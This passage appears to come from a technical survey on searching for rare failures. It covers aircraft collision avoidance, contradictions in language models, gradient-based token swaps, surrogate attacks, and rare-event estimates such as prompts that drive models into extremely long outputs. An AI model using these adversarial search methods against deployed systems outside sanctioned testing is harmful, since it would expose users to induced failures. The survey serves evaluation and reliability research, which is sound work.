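Finding any failure at all may be too easy. If an oncoming car swerves at the last moment, no self-driving system can avoid the crash, so a search that can control the other car will soon find one. Engineers want to know which failures are likely. One solution is to include the probability of the disturbances, p(x), in the cost:

c′(x) = c(x) − λp(x).

The constant λ sets how much plausibility counts. The search returns absurd failures if λ is too small and favors ordinary, safe encounters if it is too large. Another version uses the plain cost until it finds a failure, then searches only for more probable ones.

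Adaptive stress testing builds the same preference into reinforcement learning. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) give the search a reward of log p(xₜ | sₜ) at each step, where xₜ is the disturbance and sₜ is the current state. If the simulation ends in a failure, the search also receives a fixed reward R. Otherwise it loses d, the distance by which the aircraft missed each other. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among the sequences that cause a failure, the one with the highest total reward is the most likely. R has to be large enough that the search never gets a higher total reward by leaving the aircraft in ordinary flight.

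An example from driving shows what the logarithms do. In *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) gave another driver a probability of 0.01 per time step for a medium burst of speed and 0.001 for a major one. Suppose that either three medium bursts or one major burst would cause a crash. Leaving aside the undisturbed steps, the three medium bursts have a probability of one in a million and a log reward of −13.8, while the major burst has a probability of one in a thousand and a log reward of −6.9. The search should therefore return the major burst. But the researchers chose these probabilities because they had no driving data, and different numbers could have reversed the order. They also criticize adaptive stress testing because it looks for the most likely failure and may not explore the full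 range of failures. A tester who fixes the most likely failure may still not know about the second most likely one.

### Near collisions in ACAS X

Lee and colleagues used adaptive stress testing on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb or descend. The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied it as a compiled program, so the testers couldn't see or set its internal state. Instead they controlled the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. Each seed fixes the random disturbances at one step, so replaying the seeds recreates the encounter.

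They searched over seeds with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that also plays board games. Each branch of the tree is a choice of seed, and each simulation follows branches down the tree before continuing at random to the end of the encounter. At every junction, the search picks the branch with the highest value of

Q + c√(log N / n),

where Q is the average reward after taking that branch, N is the number of visits to the junction, n is the number of visits to the branch, and c is a constant. The second term favours branches that the search has rarely tried. Since there are far too many seeds to try them all, the search adds a new one only when a junction has fewer than 0.5 × N^0.85 branches. After 100 visits, that allows about 25.

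The researchers ran this search from 100 realistic starting positions for two aircraft, with 2,000 iterations each, and found near collisions from 18 of them. With three aircraft, they found near collisions from 25 of 100 starting positions. For two aircraft, ordinary sampling found none in the same computing time. In one two-aircraft case, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that the simulated pilot took to respond. The lower aircraft then followed the instruction to climb and flew up toward the other.

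The 18% is the share of searches that succeeded, not a failure rate. In a separate test of a later prototype, about six million random encounters from the same statistical model produced a near-collision rate of 0.017%, roughly a thousand times lower than 18%.

Some of the failures were faults that engineers could fix. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and in one three-aircraft case all three received conflicting messages and the same climb rate, so they got no farther apart vertically. The developers already knew about this fault, which is good evidence that the search can find real faults. Other failures were less useful, such as those in which a pilot flying level suddenly dived or climbed at a passing aircraft. Lee and colleagues think that such manoeuvres are even rarer than their model implied, because the simulator left out the early alerts that make pilots aware of nearby traffic.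 The likelihood term could not correct for that omission.

The same method can compare two systems. Lee and colleagues ran ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, side by side and rewarded the search for near collisions that happened with one but not the other. They used 2,700 starting positions in each direction and kept the ten best encounters from each position. They found 28 near collisions that occurred only with ACAS X and 39 that occurred only with TCAS. The 28 came from 10 starting positions, so many of them were probably variations on the same few problems.

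### From near collisions to contradictions

Most parts of this method have a counterpart in a search for contradictions:

| Testing aircraft | Finding contradictions |
|---|---|
| Disturbance sequence | Set of related inputs x₁, …, xₙ |
| Limits on what pilots and weather can do | Relation P |
| One simulation | One model call per input |
| Safety rule | Relation Q |
| Robustness, which the search lowers | Violation score, which the search raises |
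| Probability of the disturbances | Input distribution over sets |

Robustness is positive when a system passes, so the violation score is robustness with its sign reversed. The signed score for the election example already has this form, but a negation check needs a tolerance, because its ordinary score is zero only when the answers match exactly. If the tester allows the two probabilities to miss a total of 1 by up to 0.2, the robustness is

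0.2 − |Pr(A) + Pr(not A) − 1|.

Forecasts of 0.6 and 0.5 give a robustness of 0.1 and a violation score of −0.1. Forecasts of 0.7 and 0.6 are a violation, with a robustness of −0.1 and a violation score of 0.1. If a set has to pass several checks, the tester can join them with "and" and use the smallest robustness, provided the scales are comparable.

Every change the search makes must preserve P. If it changes one question in a pair without the other, the answers may differ for good reason. The safest approach is to let the search change only x₁ and derive the other inputs from it. On a chessboard without pawns, it could move a rook and then rotate the new position. For forecasting questions, it could change the country, date or threshold in a template that also generates the negated question. Simulated annealing already has a technique for such constraints, which calculates how far the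 search can move in a given direction before breaking a limit and then picks a step within that range. Genetic algorithms need more care, since joining halves of two chess positions can produce a board with two white kings.

The comparison of ACAS X with TCAS also applies to AI models. To look for contradictions that an update has introduced, a tester could score each set by the new model's violation score minus the old model's.

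Researchers have already adapted several of these searches to language models. *ProbeLLM* (2026) uses Monte Carlo tree search over test questions, extending those that have tended to lead to failures while also trying those it has explored less. It compares each answer with a verified reference answer, but a consistency check could replace that comparison if each node in the tree held a set of questions instead of one. Katz and colleagues report that others have applied adaptive stress testing itself to language models.

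### Where the analogy breaks

Two aircraft have to come close before they collide, so a near miss is a useful clue when searching for a collision. Text may not offer such clues, because there is no halfway point between one word and another, and changing a single word can change the answer completely. Annealing, Bayesian optimization and the cross-entropy method, in their usual forms, all assume that inputs vary continuously within fixed ranges. Elimelech and colleagues note that genetic algorithms can generally handle discrete inputs, which makes them a natural choice for text and chess positions, but they still work only if the scores of related inputs are informative.

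Flat scores are also likely to be common. If a model rounds its probabilities to the nearest 0.05, many small edits will leave the violation score unchanged. If it answers only yes or no, every consistent set may get the same score. *Adaptive Distraction* (2025), which searches for additions to a question that lead a model to the wrong answer, addresses this problem by measuring how often the model still answers correctly after each change. A fall from ten correct answers in ten to seven can guide the search even though the model's usual answer is still right. For contradictions, the tester could measure how often repeated answers break the check. However, ten repetitions require ten times as much computation per trial, and random variation may then account for much of what the search finds.

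Another remedy for flat scores is to spread the tests out instead of relying on the scores. *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications* (2025) chose inputs that differed from earlier ones and found more failures on a fixed budget across 46 prompt templates. This also helps when failures lie in many separate regions, because a search guided only by its best score would keep returning to one of them.

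Preserving a question's meaning is harder than obeying a speed limit, because no simulator enforces it. Suppose a search rewrites a question step by step, and each rewrite keeps the meaning with probability 0.98. After 20 steps, only about 67% of the questions still have the original meaning. The search makes this worse, because a question whose meaning has changed will often get a different answer and therefore a high violation score. The optimizer will select these questions unless the tester checks P separately from the score. Checking each rewrite against the original question, not just the previous version, would at least stop small changes from building up.

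Finally, aircraft can climb and turn only so fast, and engineers can learn from records how pilots usually fly. Katz and colleagues describe statistical models of encounters based on nine months of radar data covering much of the continental United States. But a language model accepts any string of characters, so an unrestricted search may drift into nonsense. *How Toxic Can You Get?* (2025) tries to avoid this in a search for toxic replies by evolving prompts that read like natural conversation. A tester could also copy the likelihood term from adaptive stress testing by adding up the log-probabilities that a separate language model gives to each word. Every extra word lowers that sum, so it would need a correction for length to avoid favouring short questions. It would also measure only how natural the wording is, and a fluent question may still be one that no user would ask.

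## The case for using gradients and other model internals

A black-box search has to try a change to learn its effect, while someone who has the model's weights can calculate the effects of all small changes at once. Neural networks consist mostly of operations with known derivatives, so one backward pass through the network gives the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to each input value. Developers use the same calculation in training. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Estimating the gradient by slightly changing one value at a time takes 3,073 runs of the model, while calculating it exactly takes only a few times as much computation as a single run.

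Researchers who favour white-box methods argue that this advantage grows as failures become rarer. If only a few directions out of thousands move two related answers apart, nearly all random changes are wasted, but the gradient gives those directions immediately.

### Turning a rule into a loss

A gradient search needs a score that changes smoothly with the input. Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019), in *DL2*, showed how to build one from almost any logical rule. Each rule gets a loss L, which is zero when the rule holds and positive when it fails:

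| Rule | Loss |
|---|---|
| a ≤ b | max(a − b, 0) |
| R and S | L(R) + L(S) |
| R or S | L(R) × L(S) |

The sum is zero only if both parts are zero, and the product is zero if either part is. The system handles "not" by rewriting the rule. For example, "not (a ≤ b)" becomes "b < a", which has the loss max(b − a, 0) plus a fixed penalty if a = b. The system also rewrites "if R then S" as "not R, or S".

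For probabilities, an implication has a simpler form. If event A implies event B, then B must be at least as likely as A. Minervini and Riedel (2018), in *Adversarially Regularising Neural NLI Models to Integrate Logical Background Knowledge*, score a violation of such a rule as

max(p(A) − p(B), 0).

When A consists of several conditions, they use the lowest of the conditions' probabilities. Like Yuan and colleagues' overlap penalty, this loss is zero wherever the model is consistent, so a search that starts there has no gradient to follow. Fischer and colleagues search for a counterexample by minimizing the loss of the opposite rule, p(B) < p(A). Apart from the penalty for ties, that loss is max(p(B) − p(A), 0), which is positive while the model is consistent and shrinks as the model nears a contradiction. Minimizing it is the same as raising the signed violation score, p(A) − p(B), until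 the score reaches zero.

### One gradient step

Here is one step on an invented model. The model reads some background on an election and answers two questions in separate calls: will the candidate win by at least 1% of the vote, and by at least 5%? Two numbers describe the background. The first, a, is the strength of the candidate's polls, and the second, b, is the amount of talk about landslides. The model's two probabilities are

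p₁ = σ(0.5 + a − 0.5b) and p₅ = σ(−0.5 + a + b),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. The flaw is that talk of landslides raises p₅ but lowers p₁.

1. At a = 0 and b = 0, p₁ is 0.62 and p₅ is 0.38. The answers are consistent, and the violation score p₅ − p₁ is −0.24.
2. The slope of σ is p(1 − p), which is 0.235 for both answers. The gradient of the score is therefore 0.235 × 1 − 0.235 × 1 = 0 for a, and 0.235 × 1 − 0.235 × (−0.5) = 0.35 for b.
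3. With a step size of 2, a stays at 0 and b rises to 0.7.
4. Now p₁ is σ(0.15) = 0.54 and p₅ is σ(0.2) = 0.55. The score is 0.01, so the model contradicts itself.

Better polls raise both forecasts equally, so the gradient for a is zero and the step changes only b. Both questions share the same background, so the step preserves the relation P between them. In a real network, b would be one direction among thousands, and the search would usually need many steps.

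### Early searches, 2017 to 2019

Researchers developed these methods on image classifiers and small text models, before today's language models existed. In *Adversarial Sets for Regularising Neural Link Predictors*, Minervini, Demeester and colleagues (2017) studied networks that score possible facts. A network that gives high scores to "a cat is a feline" and "a feline is an animal" should also give a high score to "a cat is an animal". The network represents each thing as a list of numbers called an embedding, and the search adjusted three embeddings at once by following the gradient of the violation score.

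For some simple networks, they could calculate the worst violation without searching. Take the rule that if a country has a certain capital, the country contains that city. One type of network scores a fact by multiplying the two embeddings and the relation's weights θ, position by position, and adding up the results. If all embedding values lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible violation is the sum over positions i of

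max(θᵢ(capital) − θᵢ(contains), 0).

If no "capital" weight exceeds the matching "contains" weight, this sum is zero and no pair of places can break the rule. This proves consistency, which sampling can't do, but nobody has a comparable formula for a large language model.

The weakness of this search is that the worst embeddings it finds may be far from those of any actual animal or city, so the violation may never occur in use. Minervini and colleagues considered this an advantage because they wanted to teach the network general rules rather than specific facts, but a tester needs a real example.

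Minervini and Riedel applied the same kind of loss to sentences. They tested three models that predict whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. One of their rules is that if one sentence contradicts another, the second also contradicts the first. On a standard training set, they took the pairs that each model labeled as contradictions and ran the model again with the sentences swapped. The most consistent model, ESIM, broke the rule on 9.8% of these pairs, and the least consistent, cBiLSTM, on 46.2%. cBiLSTM also failed to predict that a sentence entails itself for nearly a quarter of sentences.

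To find edits that raised the violation score, the researchers tried changing single words, removing phrases and inserting phrases from other sentences. A language model filtered out unnatural sentences. In one case, small edits to a pair of sentences about a swimming dog raised the score from 0.00 to 0.99. The search didn't use gradients, although the loss is differentiable. It compared scores, so anyone who could see the model's output probabilities could have run it. The researchers used gradients only to retrain the models afterwards.

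Fischer and colleagues used gradients to change inputs. In their system, a user writes a rule, and an optimizer adjusts the input until the loss reaches zero or two minutes pass. One query asks for an image that one network reads as an 8 and another as a 9, with the top of the image fixed. They tried 18 types of query on five image datasets, and the system usually found an answer within 40 seconds. When it found none, they couldn't tell whether an answer existed.

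They also found that a loss with many terms is hard to minimize, especially if the terms have different scales, because the optimizer mainly reduces the largest terms. Their system therefore takes simple limits on the input out of the loss and enforces them directly. In one query, this removed 6,144 limits on pixel values and left 11 terms in the loss. A search for contradictions could similarly enforce P at every step and use the loss only for Q.

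One of their results suggests how much a gradient search can add. They required image classifiers to respect similarities between classes, for example by rating a picture of a car as more like a truck than a dog. A normally trained network obeyed such rules on 94% of ordinary images, but on only 50% when the test also covered slightly altered versions of each image. The comparison is rough because the two figures seem to come from separate training runs. The 50% figure also doesn't measure how often the network breaks the rules on ordinary images.

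### DeepXplore and neuron coverage

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, compared several networks trained for the same task. If two of them classify the same image differently, at least one must be wrong. The search starts from an image x that every network assigns to class c, picks one network j at random, and follows the gradient of

Σₖ≠ⱼ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂fₙ(x),

where Fₖ(x)[c] is the probability that network k gives to class c. Raising the first term keeps the other networks at class c, while the second moves network j away from it. The third term raises the output of a neuron n that no earlier test has activated, and the constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance. The system adjusts each step to keep the image realistic, for example by making all the pixels brighter or darker by the same amount.

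In tests of 15 models, Pei and colleagues found thousands of disagreements among networks, averaging about one per second on a laptop. In one case, a driving network steered left on a photograph of a road but steered right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker copy. That pair is also a contradiction within a single model. A tester could search for such pairs directly by replacing the other networks in the formula with the same model's answer to a related input.

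The third term started a line of research on neuron coverage, the share of neurons that a set of tests activates. Researchers hoped that higher coverage would expose more faults, as running more lines of code does in ordinary software. But according to *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019), 25 random inputs can activate nearly all the neurons in a network, and after that the measure can't guide a search. Later measures were based on how neurons vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, object that a leading measure of this kind depends on the order of the tests and need not rise as testers add more tests.

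The results for coverage on language models are also weak. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested seven coverage measures on models such as GPT-2 and LLaMA. Inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs with harmless noise, and guiding a search by coverage produced only 3% to 5% more adversarial examples. The case for white-box methods on language models therefore has to rest on other internal signals, such as gradients and attention.

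Most later work on logical losses has used them to train models, not to search for violations. *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (2019) used such losses to train a sentence-inference model that was accurate and consistent. *Logic of Differentiable Logics* (Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2023) built a common language for comparing different ways of translating rules into losses. A model trained on a rule may pass tests of that rule without being more consistent elsewhere, so testers should keep some rules out of training.

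### Attention weights in human-rights cases

Fluri and colleagues tested a simpler kind of white-box access on a model that predicts whether a country breached the European Convention on Human Rights. Each case is a list of facts in ordinary prose. Legal-BERT, a small language model trained on legal text, turns each fact into a vector. The researchers trained an attention layer on top that weights each fact, and a final layer that outputs the probability of a breach. The model was right in 81.6% of test cases.

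They sampled 500 test cases, had GPT-3.5-turbo reword one fact at a time, and checked by hand that the meaning stayed the same. They chose the fact in two ways:

- Random: they picked ten facts from each case and made three paraphrases of each, for 30 tests per case.
- Most attention: they picked the fact with the largest attention weight and made three paraphrases of it, for 3 tests per case.

With random facts, the model was very consistent, and its decision flipped only when the original probability was close to 50%. With the most-attended fact, the decision flipped in 50% of the cases where the model had predicted no breach, and in 7% of those where it had predicted a breach.

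The 50% figure applies to a minority of cases. The model's accuracy, precision (81.4%) and recall (93.3%) imply that it predicts a breach in about three-quarters of test cases. If the 500 cases are typical, about 18% of all decisions flipped, which is still far too many for a model whose decisions should never depend on the wording of one fact.

This is good evidence that even limited internal access can lead testers to a weak spot, and using attention took a tenth as many tests per case as choosing facts at random. It's unclear how much better attention is than random choice, because Fluri and colleagues don't give an overall flip rate for random facts. They also excluded the first fact of each case and facts under 120 characters from the random test but don't mention doing so for the attention test, which could explain some of the difference.

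Attention weights also provide less information than gradients. They show how much each fact counts, but not which new wording would change the answer, so the paraphrases were still guesses. A black-box tester could get a similar ranking by deleting each fact in turn and measuring how far the probability moves, which takes one call per fact. The experiment also used a small, older model with a single attention layer over whole facts. A modern language model has many attention layers over individual tokens (words or parts of words), so it doesn't produce a single list of important facts.

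### Why gradients help less on text

In the election example, b could rise smoothly from 0 to 0.7, but text has no intermediate steps. The model converts each token into an embedding, and a tester can calculate the gradient there. But a step from the embedding of "France" usually leads to a point that matches no word. The nearest real word may still be "France" or may have quite a different effect. A search over embeddings can therefore find a contradiction that no sentence produces.

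A second problem is that many models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and they usually pick each token by sampling. A tiny change to the question either leaves a sampled token as it was or replaces it with another, so the tester has no useful gradient through that choice. The tester can hold the reasoning fixed and calculate how the final answer depends on the question, but this leaves out how changing the question would change the reasoning. Turning the reasoning off restores the gradient, but the tester is then studying the model in a mode that people may not use. If a forecaster searches the web, the tester also has no usable gradient through the search engine.

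Internal access helps when rounded answers make the violation score flat. A model that always writes 0.60 still gives some probability to other numbers. If it gives 70% to 0.60 and 30% to 0.65, the average is 0.615, and that average shifts smoothly as the input changes, even when the written answer stays the same.

The last obstacle is access. The companies that build the strongest models can run white-box searches on them, but outsiders usually can't and have to rely on the companies' reports.

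### Ranked token swaps and surrogate models

One reply to the problem of discrete tokens is to use the gradient only to decide which real words to try. *HotFlip* (2017) introduced this method for text classifiers. If g is the gradient of the violation score at one position in the text, the estimated effect of replacing the old token there with a new one is

g · (e_new − e_old),

where e_old and e_new are the tokens' embeddings. Suppose embeddings have two numbers, g is (0.3, −0.1), "France" is (0.2, 0.5) and "Peru" is (0.9, 0.1). The estimate for changing France to Peru is 0.3 × 0.7 + (−0.1) × (−0.4) = 0.25.

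With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 20-token question has about two million possible single-token swaps. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) explains that one backward pass can estimate how every swap would change the score, so the tester doesn't have to run the model on each one. The estimate assumes a small change, but replacing a token is a large one, so the tester then runs the model on the highest-ranked swaps and keeps the one that raises the actual score most.

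The tester can preserve P in a pair of questions about the same country by allowing only country names in that position and making the same swap in both questions. The tester then adds the two estimates. For paraphrase checks, *OutFlip* (2021) describes a version that accepts only replacement words with the same part of speech as the original and a similar embedding. That helps, but opposites such as "rise" and "fall" can also have similar embeddings, so someone still has to check the result.

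Searching with gradient-ranked swaps works on some current models but not others. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that, in a test unrelated to contradictions, such a search succeeded on fine-tuned versions of Gemma and OLMo, but not on Qwen. The search also has to start from scratch on every text. *White-to-Black* (2019) addresses this by training a second model on the swaps that HotFlip finds. Rare-event researchers likewise use gradients to train models that propose failures.

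When the target model is closed, a tester can search on an open model, called a surrogate, and then put the resulting questions to the target. This needs few calls to the target, but it works only if the two models share weaknesses. Minervini and Riedel found that two models, DAM and ESIM, shared some. They took the 100 test pairs on which DAM was most inconsistent, added each pair in reverse order and labelled the reversed pairs by hand. DAM's accuracy was 47% on this set and 86% on the ordinary test. ESIM, which was not used to choose the pairs, scored 72% and 87%. Reversed pairs may be harder for any model, so ESIM's drop probably overstates how much the two models' weaknesses overlap.

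Surrogates are likely to work best for faults that many models have in common, such as trouble with negation. The rarest contradictions in a strong model may come from peculiarities of its own training, and a surrogate's gradients don't guide the search toward those contradictions. If questions found on a surrogate produce no contradictions in the target, the tester learns only that the target doesn't share those faults.

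## The case for searches that also yield a probability

Optimizers and gradient searches produce examples of failures but no failure rate, because they don't sample inputs at random. Specialists in rare-event statistics argue that a search can provide both from the same trials if it draws inputs at random from a distribution that favours failures, and records how much more likely each input was under that distribution than under the original one. The tester can then use those records to correct the failure rate for the oversampling.

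Engineers already use this approach on aircraft. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) point out that it completes all three of the tasks that Corso and colleagues distinguish. Estimating the failure rate produces a sample of failures, so the tester has a counterexample and can pick out the most likely failure. Moss and colleagues tested the method on a neural network that detects runways, using Bayesian optimization to choose which distances and angles of approach to simulate next. By 2023, the method was supplementing the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification process for the machine-learning parts of an autonomous cargo aircraft.

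Another argument is coverage. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) object that falsification tends to settle on one failure, whereas a method that estimates the whole failure rate has to account for the others too.

### Importance sampling

As before, p(x) is the probability of drawing the set x. Let F(x) be 1 if the model's answers to x violate the check and 0 if they don't. The failure rate is a sum over all sets:

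μ = Σ p(x)F(x).

Now take any other distribution q, called the proposal, and multiply and divide each term by q(x):

μ = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × F(x).

This is an average over draws from q. The tester can therefore draw n sets from q, give each one the weight w(x) = p(x)/q(x), and estimate the failure rate as

(1/n) Σ w(xᵢ)F(xᵢ).

A violation that the proposal made 1,000 times more likely counts as a thousandth of a violation. The estimate is right on average as long as the proposal gives some probability to every failure that can occur under p.

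Suppose the input distribution consists of ten million equally likely negation pairs, and the model contradicts itself on ten of them, a failure rate of one in a million. A proposal gives each of those ten pairs a probability of 0.01 and divides the remaining 0.9 among the others.

1. Violations make up a tenth of the draws, so 1,000 draws contain about 100.
2. Each violation has a weight of 0.0000001/0.01, or 0.00001.
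3. The weights of the 100 violations add up to 0.001.
4. Dividing by 1,000 draws gives 0.000001, which is one in a million.

The search has a hit rate of 10%, and the weights turn it back into the failure rate.

In practice the tester doesn't know the ten pairs in advance. The ideal proposal would draw only failures, each in proportion to its original probability, so that q(x) = p(x)F(x)/μ. Every weight would then equal μ, and a single draw would give μ exactly. But nobody can write this proposal down without knowing μ, so every practical method approximates it.

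Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, show what makes an approximation good. If r is the share of draws that fail, the variance of the estimate is

(μ²/n) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r].

The first term shrinks as failures become more common among the draws. In the second term, χ² measures how unevenly the proposal changes the probabilities of different failures, and it is zero if the proposal raises them all by the same factor. In the example, r is 0.1 and χ² is zero, so the bracket equals 9. With 1,000 draws, the standard error is then about 9.5% of the failure rate. Random sampling would need about 111 million draws for the same precision.

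### When the proposal misses half the failures

Now suppose that five of the ten contradictory pairs are about elections and five are about sports records, and the search has found only the election pairs. The proposal gives each election pair a probability of 0.02 and never draws the sports pairs. Violations still make up a tenth of the draws, but each now has a weight of 0.0000001/0.02, or 0.000005. A run with 100 violations in 1,000 draws gives an estimate of one in two million. With more draws, the estimate converges to this value, which is half the true rate.

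The results contain no warning, since the calculated standard error is still 9.5%. Testers often check the effective sample size, which falls when a few draws have most of the weight, but here every violation has the same weight, so the effective sample size is at its maximum. Yang and colleagues caution that the effective sample size can stay high however badly a proposal undersamples failures that haven't been drawn.

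Giving the sports pairs a tiny probability instead of zero satisfies the condition for being right on average, but it hardly helps. If each has a probability of one in ten billion under the proposal, a run of 1,000 draws has about one chance in two million of including a sports pair. When that happens, the pair's weight of 1,000 pushes the estimated failure rate to 100%. All other runs give half the true rate. The estimate is right on average only because about one run in two million is far too high. The true standard error is about 700 times the failure rate, but nearly every run reports a standard error of 9.5%.

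A common safeguard, called defensive sampling, takes some of the draws from the original distribution. If that share is 10%, no weight can exceed 10, so a single draw can't ruin the estimate. But the sports pairs then turn up only once in 20 million draws, a tenth as often as with plain random sampling. To find failures that the search never suggested, the tester still needs at least as many draws as random sampling would take.

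That is the most serious objection to this approach. Its advocates can reply that 1,000 random draws would almost certainly have found nothing, whereas sampling from the flawed proposal found five contradictions and measured how often those five occur. An honest report would present such an estimate as the rate of only the failures the search could reach. Someone deciding whether a model is safe needs an upper limit on the total failure rate, but this estimate gives only a lower limit, apart from sampling error.

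### Learning a proposal with the cross-entropy method

Testers can use the cross-entropy method to build the proposal. As a search, it repeatedly fits a distribution to the best-scoring draws. As an estimator, it looks for the distribution q, within some convenient family, that comes closest to the ideal proposal. This amounts to choosing q to maximize

Σ p(x)F(x) log q(x).

A proposal scores very badly on this sum if it gives almost no probability to a likely failure, because the logarithm is a large negative number. Delecki and colleagues favour the measure for that reason. The tester can't compute the sum directly, so they estimate it from draws, weighting each by p(x)/q(x), where q is the proposal that produced the draw. Without those weights, each round would be biased towards failures that were easy to find in the previous round.

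The calculation is simple for questions built from a template. Suppose one slot holds a year, with ten equally likely values, and the first batch contains four violations, three with 2031 and one with 2027. The best-fitting probability for 2031 is 3/4. Four cases are weak evidence, so the tester moves only a tenth of the way from 0.1 to 3/4, which raises the probability of 2031 to 0.165. A question about 2031 in the next batch has a weight of 0.1/0.165, or 0.61. The tester updates every slot in this way and repeats the process.

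This simple version treats the slots as independent. If the model fails on Peru in 2031 and Kenya in 2027, the proposal will also sample Peru in 2027, which wastes draws but doesn't bias the estimate. A bigger difficulty is that at a failure rate of one in a million, the first batch will usually contain no violations to learn from. The usual remedy is to fit the proposal to the best-scoring draws, as the search version does, until the batches contain real violations.

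### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting needs no formula for a proposal. The tester chooses rising levels of the violation score v, ending with the level L_m at which a set counts as a violation. By the ordinary rule for conditional probabilities,

P(v ≥ L_m) = P(v ≥ L₁) × P(v ≥ L₂ given v ≥ L₁) × … × P(v ≥ L_m given v ≥ L_{m−1}).

If there are six factors of 0.1, the product is one in a million, yet the tester never has to measure anything rarer than one in ten. The procedure is as follows:

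1. Draw 1,000 sets from the input distribution and score them.
2. Set L₁ at the score that the top 100 sets reach, so the first factor is 0.1.
3. Make random changes to those 100 sets, rejecting any change that takes the score below L₁, until there are 1,000 sets again. The changes have to follow a rule that keeps the sets distributed as the input distribution would have them above L₁.
4. Set the next level in the same way, and continue until a tenth or more of the sets are violations. The last factor is the share that are.

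The first level takes 1,000 trials and each later one takes 900, because the 100 survivors already have scores. Estimating a failure rate of one in a million therefore takes 5,500 trials. A rate ten times lower takes only 900 more, whereas random sampling would need ten times as many trials.

If the sets at each level were independent, the standard error would be about 23% of the failure rate. Random sampling would need about 18 million draws to be as precise. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026), which applies splitting to network failures, notes that the estimate is right on average when the sets are independent. But the 1,000 sets descend from 100 survivors and so resemble one another, which makes the error larger.

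Splitting can also miss a region. Suppose half the failures have near misses, so the score rises gradually as a question changes, and the other half appear suddenly when one particular word is added. The first 1,000 draws are very unlikely to include that word together with whatever else the failure needs. The search then moves toward the failures with near misses, and the estimate is again about half the true rate.

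### Rare inputs and rare outputs

A failure rate of one in a million can mean two quite different things. One question set in a million may make the model contradict itself every time, or every set may do so once in a million runs. If r(x) is the probability that the model's answers to the set x break the check, the overall failure rate is

Σ p(x)r(x),

and the same total can come from a few sets with a high r(x) or from many with a low one. Rerunning a violation shows which it is. The distinction also determines what a tester has to steer. To find rare inputs, the proposal changes the questions. To find rare outputs, it changes the probabilities with which the model writes its answer, which usually requires the model's weights.

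Two studies from 2026 measured failures across different inputs. Wu and Hilton had earlier used importance sampling over random inputs to estimate how often a given token is a model's top choice for the next token. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) used school mathematics problems that models almost always solve. They built nine templates, each with about 100,000 versions that differ in their names and numbers. They asked three models each problem several times and counted a failure when the majority answer was wrong, which removes much of the effect of randomness in the outputs. They then ran ten rounds of the cross-entropy method and estimated the failure rate with defensive sampling.

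The method worked because the failures were clustered. On a template about juggling balls, 82% of the failures by gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, involved the fraction 2/7. In one case the model calculated two-sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24. The method helped most with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, where it needed 156 times fewer trials than random sampling to get an interval of the same width. For every other combination of model and template the factor was about 17 or less, and for some the method needed no fewer trials than random sampling. The factor generally grew as Kim and colleagues took a majority vote over more answers. On one template for Qwen2.5-Math, it rose from 3.7 with four answers to 16.4 with sixteen.

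Kim and colleagues stored many answers to every version of every problem, so they could check the estimates against a very precise reference. The 99% intervals covered the reference about 99% of the time, but the researchers reported only the settings where this held. They also calculated the savings using the best sample sizes, which they identified afterwards. A tester who doesn't know the failure rate couldn't choose settings or sample sizes this way. The lowest failure rates in the study were around one in 10,000, while "five nines" (99.999%) means a failure rate of one in 100,000. Even so, the estimates showed differences between models that would score the same on ordinary tests. On one template, gpt-oss-20b failed on 0.025% of problems and Qwen2.5-Math on 0.061%.

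Splitting needs access only to a model's answers, so Eshra and colleagues could use it to test GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 through a commercial interface. It also needs inputs that can change in small steps, so their method, RARETRAP, draws 200 random numbers from a bell curve and uses the embeddings of a small open model to turn them into a 40-token prompt. Changing the numbers slightly changes only some of the tokens, or none. The severity score is the length of the answer, and 20,000 tokens or more counts as a failure.

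For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, a tenth of the first 1,000 answers had at least 878 tokens. The next two levels were 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and about a third of the final sample reached 20,000. The estimated rate is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.0335%,

from 3,700 trials. The same number of random prompts would have produced about one such answer, too few for a useful estimate. GPT-5.4, at its "xhigh" reasoning setting, had a rate of 1.31%, from 1,900 trials. Random sampling would have found about 25 failures in that many trials, so splitting gained little. In nearly all of GPT-5.4's failures, hidden reasoning used up the whole allowance and the model returned no visible text.

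These rates are for strings of tokens that needn't form a sentence. Eshra and colleagues present them as controlled comparisons, not as forecasts of what users will see. They ran the open models without randomness but the two commercial models at their default settings, so the commercial figures reflect both rare inputs and rare outputs. In four comparisons on open models, the average of five RARETRAP runs fell within the 95% interval from random sampling. Eshra and colleagues claim accuracy only for the range of rates in those comparisons, and nobody has yet checked whether the method stays accurate for much rarer failures.

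### Steering the model's own answers

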